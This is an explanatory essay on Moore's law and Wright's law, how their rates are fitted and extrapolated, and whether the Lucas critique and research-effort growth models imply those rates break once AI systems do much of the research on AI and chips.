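# Moore's law, Wright's law and the assumption that research inputs are exogenous

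## What Moore's law and Wright's law state and how they are fitted

Moore's law and Wright's law are empirical regularities in how technologies improve. Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters now use, states that the cost or performance of a technology improves at a constant exponential rate per year. Wright's law states that the unit cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Forecasters extend both laws to estimate what a computer chip or a solar panel will cost years from now, and researchers fit similar trends to progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The data behind the laws come mostly from decades in which people did the research, and neither law includes the number of researchers or their budgets. AI systems now do part of the research on AI, and it is an open question whether the old rates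 are still a guide.

### Moore's law: improvement against time

Moore's law was originally a narrower claim about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one until manufacturing defects push it up again. The number that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, Moore drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975, which gave 65,000 components. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so reaching that figure requires starting with about 64 components.

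Researchers later found the same shape in hard drives, chemicals and much else, at very different speeds. The general form is

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost after t years and μ is the rate. The rate is negative when cost falls, and positive for a performance measure that rises. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope μ, which is why these charts have the year on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of cost on the vertical one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give solar modules as an example: since 1980 their price has fallen by about 10% a year. That makes μ about −0.105. A module priced at $1.00 would cost 35 cents after ten such years and 12 cents after twenty. Coal, by contrast, has had no long-term price trend in 150 years, so its μ is indistinguishable from zero.

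### Wright's law: cost against experience

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the other regularity in 1936, from data on the cost of building aeroplanes. In symbols,

c(X) = c(1) · X^ω

where X is cumulative production, c(1) is the cost of the first unit and ω is a negative exponent. Logarithms again give a straight line, this time with the logarithm of cumulative production on the horizontal axis, and each doubling of X multiplies cost by 2^ω. A study of space launch, *From Sputnik to Starship*, supplies a recent case. There a 1% increase in the cumulative payload sent to space went with a 0.34% fall in launch cost per kilogram, so ω is −0.34. Two to the power of −0.34 is 0.79. Each doubling of cumulative payload therefore took about 21% off the cost, and three doublings cut it roughly in half.

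Time has dropped out of this formula. A forecaster who wants a cost for a particular year has to forecast production first.

Neither law includes the number of researchers or the money spent on research. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) write in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that Moore's law makes progress depend on time "rather than controllable factors such as research and development". Wright's law comes a little closer, because many economists treat cumulative production as a proxy for effort, on the view that a firm learns more as it produces more. The proxy is rough, since a chipmaker could double its research staff without adding to its cumulative production.

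### Fitting a law and extending it

The basic procedure is trend extrapolation, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes as finding the curve that best fits past data and extending it into the future. For Moore's law, this can be as simple as regressing log cost on the year.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead. Write y for the logarithm of cost. Then

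y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

so each year's log cost is last year's plus a constant drift μ plus a random shock n. The estimate of μ is the average yearly change. To forecast, one starts from the latest observed cost and adds μ for every year ahead. The difference from a regression shows after a bad year. Suppose a silicon shortage leaves solar modules 20% above their trend. A forecaster with a regression line expects the price to return to the old line, while one with a random walk expects the usual 10% annual decline to resume from the higher price. Shocks pile up in this model, so the forecast becomes less certain with distance. With m yearly changes in the data and a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K² is the variance of a single year's shock. The τ stands for the shocks still to come and the τ²/m for the error in μ that comes from a short record.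 The formula has no term for a change in μ itself. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends do sometimes break, and their historical tests include cases where that happened.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) models Wright's law the same way, with the yearly change in log cost equal to ω times the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a shock.

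### Why both laws fit the same data

Moore's law relates a technology's cost to time, and Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, but the two are nearly impossible to tell apart in most datasets. Lafond and colleagues credit Devendra Sahal with the explanation, which dates from 1979 and has three steps.

1. Suppose Moore's law holds, so that log cost is a straight line in time: log p(t) = log p(0) + μt.
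2. Suppose cumulative production also grows exponentially, at rate r: log X(t) = log X(0) + rt. Rearranged, t = (log X(t) − log X(0)) / r.
3. Put that expression for t into the first line. Log cost is now a constant plus (μ/r) · log X(t), which is Wright's law with ω = μ/r.

If a product's cost falls by 10% a year (μ = −0.105) while its cumulative production grows by 35% a year (r = 0.30), the identity gives ω = −0.35, a cost reduction of about 21% per doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production doubles every 2.3 years at that rate, and a 10% annual decline over 2.3 years also reduces cost by about 21%.

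Nagy and colleagues checked the identity on 62 technologies, from beer to memory chips. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. When they plotted each technology's fitted ω against its μ/r, the points clustered tightly along the line of equality. This is also why the two laws forecast about equally well. We could distinguish them only where production growth varies a lot from year to year, and Lafond and colleagues found that production usually follows a fairly smooth exponential.

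The two laws give different forecasts once the growth rate of production changes. If r in the example falls from 0.30 to 0.15, the annual cost decline slows from 10% to about 5% under Wright's law but stays at 10% under Moore's law. We can't use decades of past data to choose between these forecasts if r was constant throughout.

Any other quantity that grew at a steady exponential rate can also replace X, whether it is patents, research budgets or the number of engineers in an industry, and the resulting power law will fit just as well. A rate measured against time can therefore include the effect of steady growth in research, and the fit alone cannot show whether it does.

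### The younger laws for AI

Three measures of AI progress now get the same treatment. They differ a good deal in what they measure.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, puts its growth for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. This growth resembles Moore's law, but it also depends on how much developers spend. On the same dashboard, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold growth in compute a year, which matches the 5-fold figure only roughly because the periods differ. On these figures, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute, measured in logarithms.

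Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what Moore's law described. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half the compute doubles efficiency. They report a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, based on the compute needed to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

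Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the figure might be 60 times a year. It fits a separate line for each capability level and averages the slopes with subjective weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The essay also concedes that an earlier paper by the same author modelled efficiency as growing exponentially and depending only on time, as if every laboratory had equally good methods on any given date. One critic estimates that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

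A smooth exponential may also be the wrong shape. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, in logarithms and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, according to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage also grew with scale, from about 6-fold at a small amount of compute to 26-fold at thirty times that amount. If this pattern holds for large models, part of what appears on the charts as better algorithms comes from larger training budgets, and the efficiency and spending trends are less separate than they look.

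The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what models can do. Single benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are of little use for long trends because models soon score close to 100% on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way of joining many benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

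score(m, b) = σ(α · (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50% on it. Fitting the equation to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, yielded all the capabilities and difficulties at once. Dates played no part in the fit, and yet the best models' capabilities turned out to rise along a straight line in time.

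A straight line on the index can describe exponential growth, because the index's units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues compared their scale with each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a set success rate. Capability closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), so adding a fixed number of points each year corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor, which is the same exponential form as Moore's law.

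Epoch AI fits two lines to the published index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One line rises 6 points a year. The other is for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and rises 14 points a year from September 2024. Epoch AI fits this steeper line to 13 models and extends it to January 2027, where it reaches 170. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive because it does not account for what drives the trend.

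### Exogenous inputs and structural parameters

What those drivers are and whether they stay the same are questions about causes, and a household example illustrates the terms economists use for them. A family keeps its house at 20 °C and records its gas use each day. The boiler burns 5 cubic metres a day when it is 10 °C outside and 10 cubic metres when it is 0 °C, so the fitted rule is an extra half cubic metre for every degree colder. Outdoor temperature is an exogenous input because the boiler has no effect on the weather.

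Then the family installs a thermostat that turns the heating down when gas use climbs, so that on a freezing day the rooms stay at 18 °C. Gas use at 0 °C drops to 9 cubic metres, and the rule becomes 0.4 cubic metres per degree, although the walls are the same. Indoor temperature has become an endogenous input because it now responds to gas use, the quantity the family was trying to predict. The house still needs half a cubic metre of gas for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, as it did before, and this number is a structural parameter. Someone who knew it and knew how the thermostat worked could have predicted the new gas use on the day of installation, but the old record alone would not have been enough.

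In technology forecasting, an input is endogenous if it grows because the measured technology improves, and exogenous if its growth has other causes. A fitted law, which economists call "reduced form", is a relation estimated from past data without a model of what causes it. A structural parameter is a number in a causal model that is supposed to stay the same when circumstances change. Moore's μ and Wright's ω are fitted, and may or may not also be structural.

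A fitted trend can fail without any feedback. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) shows that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose for twenty years, at least partly because of pollution controls. A trend fitted in 1970 would have predicted that the cost would keep falling.

Endogenous inputs cause more systematic problems. Wright's law has one because people usually buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so cost affects production as well as production affecting cost. Lafond and colleagues name this problem and deliberately set it aside. Chips may have a similar feedback loop, since engineers design them on computers. In his 1965 article, Moore speculated about automated procedures that would turn a logic diagram into a working circuit without special engineering. In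 the model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms. AI labour is therefore part of research effort, which is the total quality-adjusted input of people, experiments, equipment and AI.

Forecasters estimated the rates in these laws while research staff and funding grew for reasons largely outside the technology being measured. Are those rates still useful for forecasting once AI systems do a growing share of the research on AI and chips?

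## The case that fitted rates stop holding when AI does the research

The argument that fitted rates stop holding when AI does the research comes from macroeconomics. By the early 1970s, economists had large statistical models that forecast the economy well a few quarters ahead, and they used the same models to advise governments on policy. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that success in forecasting was no evidence that the advice was sound, because a new policy changes the coefficients used to predict its effects. By the same argument, a technology's growth rate fitted while people did the research depends on people doing it, and should change when AI takes over.

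### Lucas's argument about policy

The models that Lucas criticised have the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy (output, prices, employment), x is the set of inputs from outside the model, such as tax rates, and e is a random shock. Economists estimate the coefficients θ from past data. To compare two tax policies, they put each policy's future path for x into the equation, keep θ the same, and compare the resulting paths for y.

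Lucas thought it a mistake to keep θ the same. The coefficients summarise decisions by households and firms, and those decisions depend on what people expect x to do. A family will spend more of a tax rebate if it expects one every year than if it takes this one for a windfall. When the government's habits change, people's expectations change too, and so does the coefficient that links rebates to spending. Lucas therefore replaces the arbitrary path for x with a rule,

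x(t) = G(y(t), κ, η(t))

where κ is the set of numbers that define the rule and η is a disturbance, and writes θ(κ) where the old models had θ. (Lucas's own letter for κ is λ, which growth economists use for something else.) As long as the rule stays the same, an economist sees only one value of θ and may well take it for a constant. More data from the same period will make the estimate more precise without showing what happens under another rule.

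The paper's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low. The main statistical models of the time implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted more inflation. Lucas's version uses output in place of unemployment. Each supplier sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price goes up, it has to guess how much of the rise is general inflation and how much is a real gain relative to other products, and it produces more only in response to the real gain. The result is

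output above trend = s · (inflation − expected inflation)

with s = b · v/(v + w). In this formula b is how strongly suppliers respond to a real gain, v is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and w is the variance of the general level around what people expected.

For example, suppose b is 1 and v equals w, so that s is 0.5, and people expect 2% inflation because that has been the average for decades. Output is then 1% above trend in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below trend in a year with none, and the points fall on a line. A government that relied on this line would expect 4% inflation to keep output 1% above trend every year. But once 4% is the average, people expect it, the term in brackets is zero and the extra output disappears. If the new policy also makes prices more erratic, so that w triples, s drops to 0.25 and the line's slope is wrong too.

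The error can also go the other way. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit raises business investment, implicitly assuming that firms treat every change in the credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has good reason to buy machines now. For a credit that lasts a year on average and is then unavailable for five, Lucas calculated that switching it on would raise the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the Hall–Jorgenson method implies.

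Lucas did not object to short-term forecasting. Forecasters refitted their equations often, paid little attention to data from before 1947 and, when a model had overshot for several periods in a row, lowered its intercept by the average error. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had used a model whose coefficients drift in a random walk to show that methods of this kind forecast well. But a drifting coefficient can end up anywhere, so a forecaster can be accurate about the next quarter and know almost nothing about the long run. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment when it fitted a second line to its capabilities index, with a slope of 14 points a year in place of 6. The new line may well improve the forecast for next year, but it also means that the old slope was not constant.

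The general idea is older than 1976, and Lucas credits much of it to predecessors such as Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo called a relation "autonomous" to the degree that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. In Haavelmo's example, a driver on a flat, dry road could measure exactly how a car's top speed depends on pressure on the throttle. That relation would break down as soon as something changed in the engine, but the laws of mechanics would still hold.

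### What Moore's constant contains

To find out whether Moore's law is like the throttle or like the mechanics, we need an equation with research in it. Growth economists often use one that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI algorithms:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, for example the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and dA/dt is its improvement per year. R is research effort. The exponent λ is 1 if twice the effort brings twice the progress, and below 1 if some of the extra researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the remaining problems get harder. A team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year if β is zero, and by a smaller percentage each year if β is above zero. According to the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, β is well above zero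 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's yearly growth rate, g:

g = R^λ · A^(−β)

Moore's law states that g is constant. More effort raises g and greater difficulty lowers it, so g stays constant only if R^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β. Written in growth rates, λ times the growth of R has to equal β times g, and therefore

g = (λ/β) · (growth rate of R)

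Economists call this a balanced growth path, and a technology that departs from it tends to return. If g is too high, the problems get harder faster than effort grows, so g falls; if g is too low, it rises. Decades of steadily growing research budgets would therefore produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even though progress in the equation doesn't depend on the date.

A forecaster who fits Moore's law to such data gets g and calls it μ. Part of that rate, λ/β, describes how hard the technology is to improve. The other part, the growth of effort, depends on the industry's profits, its customers and the supply of engineers. In Lucas's notation, the growth of effort is κ and the fitted rate is θ(κ).

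Suppose chip density grows by 35% a year, which with continuous compounding doubles it every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that the industry's research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.7% a year. If λ is 1, then β is 0.067/0.35, or about 0.19. The return to research, λ/β, is about 5.2, so 1% more effort eventually gives about 5.2% more density. If effort had grown by 10% a year instead, with the same physics, density would have grown by 52% a year and Moore's law would have been a doubling every 16 months.

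### Several futures for one fitted rate

Suppose a forecaster has fitted the 35% rate and research effort then changes course in year 0. The table gives the doubling time of chip density in months, assuming AI leaves λ and β unchanged.

| Research effort from year 0 | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 6.7% a year, as before | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Stops growing | 24 | 40 | 56 | keeps lengthening |
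| Doubles once, then grows 6.7% a year | 12 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Grows 6.7% a year and also in proportion to A^0.1 | 24 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Grows 6.7% a year and also in proportion to A^0.25 | 24 | 9 | 1 | reaches zero in year 22 |

If effort stops growing, a constant number of engineers face harder and harder problems. The growth rate follows g(t) = 0.35/(1 + 0.067t), which halves in about 15 years. By then density is 37 times its starting level, while extrapolating Moore's law gives 186 times, which is too high by a factor of five.

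An AI assistant that doubled every engineer's output and then never improved would amount to a single doubling of research effort. Progress would double at once to 70% a year, but the engineers would also reach the harder problems sooner, so the growth rate would fall back towards 35%. The lasting gain would be a head start of about ten years, which is how long effort growing at 6.7% a year would have taken to double anyway.

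The last two rows of the table contain a feedback loop. Effort still has its outside growth of 6.7%, but it also rises with the technology, in proportion to A^φ. This happens if better chips make AI researchers cheaper or faster. The long-run growth rate becomes

g = λ · (outside growth of R) / (β − λφ)

so the feedback cancels part of the difficulty. When φ is 0.1, each doubling of density adds about 7% to effort. That sounds modest, but it cancels roughly half of the 0.19, and the long-run rate approximately doubles, from 35% to 73% a year. The change is slow. Ten years in, density doubles every 18 months, exactly as it does ten years after a one-off doubling of effort. Someone who measured only the doubling time in that year could not tell the two apart, although one trend is speeding up and the other is slowing down.

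The formula stops holding when λφ is larger than β. Each improvement then raises effort by more than enough to offset the harder problems, and the growth rate rises without limit. With φ at 0.25 and outside growth continuing, density in the model becomes infinite in year 22. If outside growth stops in year 0, the feedback still makes density infinite in year 49. No real chip will have infinite density, so the sensible reading is that growth accelerates until something outside the equation stops it, such as the size of atoms or the time it takes to build a factory.

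The argument therefore allows for a slowdown as well as an acceleration. The 35% fits the past equally well whichever row of the table comes next, and AI could plausibly lead to any of them. Companies might stop hiring engineers because AI does the routine work, and if the AI then improved slowly, total effort would level off and the trend would bend downwards. People who cite the Lucas critique in debates about AI usually have acceleration in mind, but the critique only removes the support for the 24-month figure, and choosing another requires evidence about how effort will grow.

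Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated the feedback for AI research itself. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if progress speeds up while all outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay constant. This happens when λφ exceeds β. By their calibration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way, but add that the gain per point has been rising lately.

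A feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is still enough to break a fitted law. If the feedback cancels 60% of the difficulty (nine out of fifteen) while outside inputs keep growing at their old pace, the formula above gives a long-run rate two and a half times as high as with no feedback. The calibration is too crude to support that figure as a forecast.

### From Good's machine to researchers on chips

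The oldest version of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, the year of Moore's article, and does not mention growth rates. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes his paragraph in full. Cunningham and colleagues argue that better machines need not lead to an explosion. Each machine might design a better one but take longer to do it than its predecessor did, because the easy improvements have already been made or some necessary input has run short.

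Twenty years later, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, presented a variant based on computer speed. Solomonoff started from computers whose speed doubles at regular intervals and reasoned that once AI designs the processors, faster processors make the designers faster, so the intervals shrink. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the same idea in a mailing list post, Yudkowsky (1996), *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. In the post, computer power doubles every two years, and then "every two *subjective* years", meaning years as the researchers experience them. If the researchers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the series adds up to four years. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, asked what follows,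 given that computers become twice as fast every two years, once AIs running on those computers do the research.

In the 1996 post, Yudkowsky was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would need longer for each step. Yudkowsky answered that difficulty did not matter, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". His answer assumes what Hanson doubted. If two subjective years always brought another doubling, β would be zero, and the industry would not have needed 18 times as much research effort to stay on its trend.

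The correction matters less than one might expect. If engineers think faster in proportion to A, then φ is 1. If their speed rises continuously and their number stays constant, computing power in the chip illustration becomes infinite after just under three years when β is zero, and after three and a half years when β is 0.19. Hanson's objection would hold only if β were above 1, which would require research effort to have grown faster than chip density. Yudkowsky's assumption that φ is 1 is the weaker point, because faster thinking does not speed up etching machines or laboratory tests. Total research effort would therefore rise by less than thinking speed.

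The blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why past data cannot show which variable drives Moore's law. Progress could be exponential "in the number of orbits of Mars around the Sun" or in the time that researchers spend thinking and building. Human brains run at a constant speed, so the two quantities have always grown in step, and every observation fits both. Forecasters have the same trouble telling Moore's law from Wright's law when production grows steadily. Yudkowsky prefers thinking time because we know that engineers cause chips to improve and that Mars does not. He calls the post's scenario, in which the entire economy runs on its own chips, not "the tiniest bit realistic", and uses it only to show how strong feedback changes a growth curve.

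The post also distinguishes running on computers from using them. Tim Tyler, a regular reader, had objected that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers work on computers. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to 19 if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and fall to 17 if they received sealed ones from 2018. A former Intel engineer disagreed in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, estimating that computers from ten years ahead might make a chip's design cycle hundreds of times faster. Those computers might not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes at all, the engineer thought, since much of it consists of physical experiments. Yudkowsky conceded having had no idea how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips.

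Tyler's objection is partly right, as the research equation shows. If a feedback of φ = 0.1 had been at work all along, the observed rate of 35% would already include it, and β would have to be 0.29 instead of 0.19 to fit the same history. The old rate would then continue to hold unless AI made φ larger. Hanson noted in the same discussion that a loop of factors that each encourage the next does not have to produce accelerating growth, and the case with A^0.1 is an example.

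Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is the one that names Lucas. It begins with a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart of Moore's law continued smoothly past the point where a $1,000 computer equals a human brain, up to a computer equal to a billion brains. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers into a period with such minds in it. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going. On that view, the trend is given, and the researchers' intelligence adjusts to whatever the trend requires. Yudkowsky thought the causation ran the other way and that the pace of chip progress "should be a function of the engineers".

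The paper fairly presents the objection a sceptic might raise, that the number of transistors per year is a solid observation, whereas nobody has ever measured "difficulty" or "knowledge", and one can invent underlying curves to support almost any forecast. Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case, minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in under 21 hours. It is hard to believe they would still need 18 months for the next generation of chips. The example shows that calendar time cannot be what drives progress. It does not help much with an AI that speeds up research by 10%, where the error from ignoring the speedup could be smaller than the error from guessing at an unmeasured curve.

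Yudkowsky also argues that rising difficulty would not prevent an explosion, because a difficulty curve steep enough to do so would also have kept human engineers from making exponential progress. This argument leaves out the growth of effort, since progress can be exponential even with β well above zero if research budgets rise fast enough. But Yudkowsky notes that Intel's research spending rose exponentially, only more slowly than the number of transistor operations per second, and a footnote quotes Carl Shulman's remark that "Intel does not employ 343 million people". Because effort rose more slowly, β is below 1. The conclusion therefore still holds for researchers who run entirely on chips, provided that their tools keep pace with them, a condition Yudkowsky acknowledges. In that scenario the old Moore's law is a lower limit on progress, because the researchers stay as numerous as before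 and only gain speed, but this does not apply to an industry where AI replaces engineers and total effort stops growing.

Some economists still make the assumption behind Kurzweil's chart. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which AI can perform every task below a certain level of complexity. That level rises exponentially at a rate set outside the model, "in line with regularities such as Moore's Law". AI can do all human work within 20 years in one scenario and within five in another. That work includes chip design and AI research, yet the level rises at the same rate until AI can do all of it. This simplification is reasonable in a paper about wages, but it makes the scenarios' dates inputs to the model, so they are not evidence about when AI will reach that point. In an extension that adds a research sector, enough automation can make output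 take off towards a singularity.

### Where the analogy with Lucas is loose

In Lucas's examples, people change their behaviour because their expectations change. When AI enters research, the source of an input changes, but engineers need not expect anything new, and λ and β may stay the same. If they do, an economist with R in the model could insert the new path for research effort and get the right answer, although Lucas declared this procedure invalid for policy. Moore's law fails for the simpler reason that it leaves out research effort, so it resembles Haavelmo's throttle more than Lucas's shifting coefficients. The remedy is also easier, at least in principle, because forecasters can try to measure R and estimate λ and β. If AI also changed λ and β, the research equation would have the same weakness as the law it replaced, and the comparison with Lucas would be much closer.

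In a footnote to his 1976 paper, Lucas allows that some coefficients drift for reasons unrelated to expectations, and suggests that a random walk probably describes the effect of technological change on production quite well. A random walk is as likely to go down as up, but if AI systems keep improving and keep taking on more of the research, their effect on the growth of research effort has a direction. A forecaster who kept the old trend and only widened the error bars would then center them in the wrong place.

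Expectations may matter in the chip industry after all. Yudkowsky mentions the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to deliver the doubling the industry expected, spending more when the problems were hard and less when they were easy. A related suggestion from the 2008 discussion is that Intel's customers pay for multiples of computing power, so Intel spends only what it needs to reach the next multiple. In either case, research effort grows in response to the trend. An AI that halved the cost of research might then lead Intel to halve its budget, and density would keep doubling every 24 months until a competitor used the same AI to move faster and customers came to expect more. At that point Lucas's original argument would apply fully. Yudkowsky thought the hypothesis was testable, since someone at Intel must have made those spending decisions, but he saw no obvious way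 to check it from existing data.

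## The case that the trends can be extended without modelling research

A forecaster can accept all of Lucas's argument and still extend the past trend. Research effort may well drive chip density, but nobody knows how much effort there will be in 2035, and a forecast based on an estimate of it may be less accurate than one that leaves it out. We can test which method predicts better, and the people who extend trends have tested theirs thousands of times.

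The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) takes this attitude to AI. Its main evidence is the length of task that AI can reliably complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. In a simple extrapolation, that length doubles every five to seven months. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in a preprint that the curve was S-shaped and about to flatten, and on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. This anecdote supports extrapolation but covers only one day, and the systematic evidence comes from older technologies.

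### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

In a hindcast, a researcher forecasts from the data available at some past date and compares the forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this from every possible starting year in 53 cost series. For each forecast, they used only six years of data, averaged the five yearly changes, and projected that average forward by up to 20 years. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

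Transistor prices jump around about ten times as much as the cost of milk, so the raw errors are not comparable. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's own recent volatility. If costs follow a random walk with a constant drift, the average squared error after this adjustment should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

with m yearly changes in the data and a forecast τ years ahead, as before. The first factor is new and allows for having estimated the volatility from so few points. With m at 5, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead, 60 for ten years and 200 for twenty. Taking square roots, the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. Random shocks partly cancel, so at first the error grows more slowly than the horizon. Later the main problem is a wrong slope, which adds the same amount of error every year.

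The real errors grew in this way, but their squares were about twice as large as the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond got a close match by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year, a figure they chose for that purpose. Estimates from the individual series averaged about 25%, but a statistical test rejected that value. The width of the error bands was therefore partly fitted to the hindcasts, although only one number was adjusted to fit 6,391 forecasts.

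Farmer and Lafond also found more direct evidence that the rates are constant. Their forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, by roughly as much as a constant rate would imply. If a technology's rate of improvement drifted, older data would mislead, and a forecaster would do better to use only the last few years.

The forecast bands are wide. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly price changes. Their parameters imply a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with a 95% band from 2 cents to $1.18, and about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

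The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slower than predicted by forecasts made more than 11 years ahead. The sample also differs greatly from AI, with 39 chemicals and metals and only four kinds of electronic hardware.

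The larger difficulty is that people did the research in all of these years. Farmer and Lafond left broken trends in their data, so the error bands allow for breaks, but only of the size and frequency that these industries had. If AI takes over much of the research, that may be a different kind of event, and more hindcasts on polyethylene would not show how wide the bands should be.

### Forecasts that knew future production

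Lafond and colleagues tested whether knowing one input, cumulative production, improves forecasts for 51 products and technologies. They compared Wright's law with a plain time trend, giving Wright's law the actual production figures for the years ahead, which no real forecaster has. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, and the clearest gain came at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by.

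Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Christopher Magee and others on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, had not grown exponentially. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the input determines how fast costs fall. But they also cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth in which experience curves were far better than time trends. Tsai and colleagues, who reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation, write that no forecasting method is generally accepted as superior.

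The near-tie is weaker evidence for time trends than it looks. Production grew smoothly in most of these series, so the test could show little about what happens when an input changes pace. The researchers who made the best case for simple extrapolation also do not claim that inputs are irrelevant. Lafond and colleagues list research spending among the important factors their model omits. They recommend the time trend for "business as usual" and Wright's law for policies that would change production, provided that production does cause costs to fall. Farmer and Lafond expected that adding data on production, patents or research would improve their method.

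### Tools that improve tools

Extrapolators can reply that AI is the latest in a long series of research tools. Hanson made this argument in 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that companies that make tools also use them, and that some tools help improve each other. This mutual improvement contributes to ordinary growth. Occasionally it is unusually strong and a group of tools improves very fast, but these bursts usually end soon. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it did not outpace the rest of the industry.

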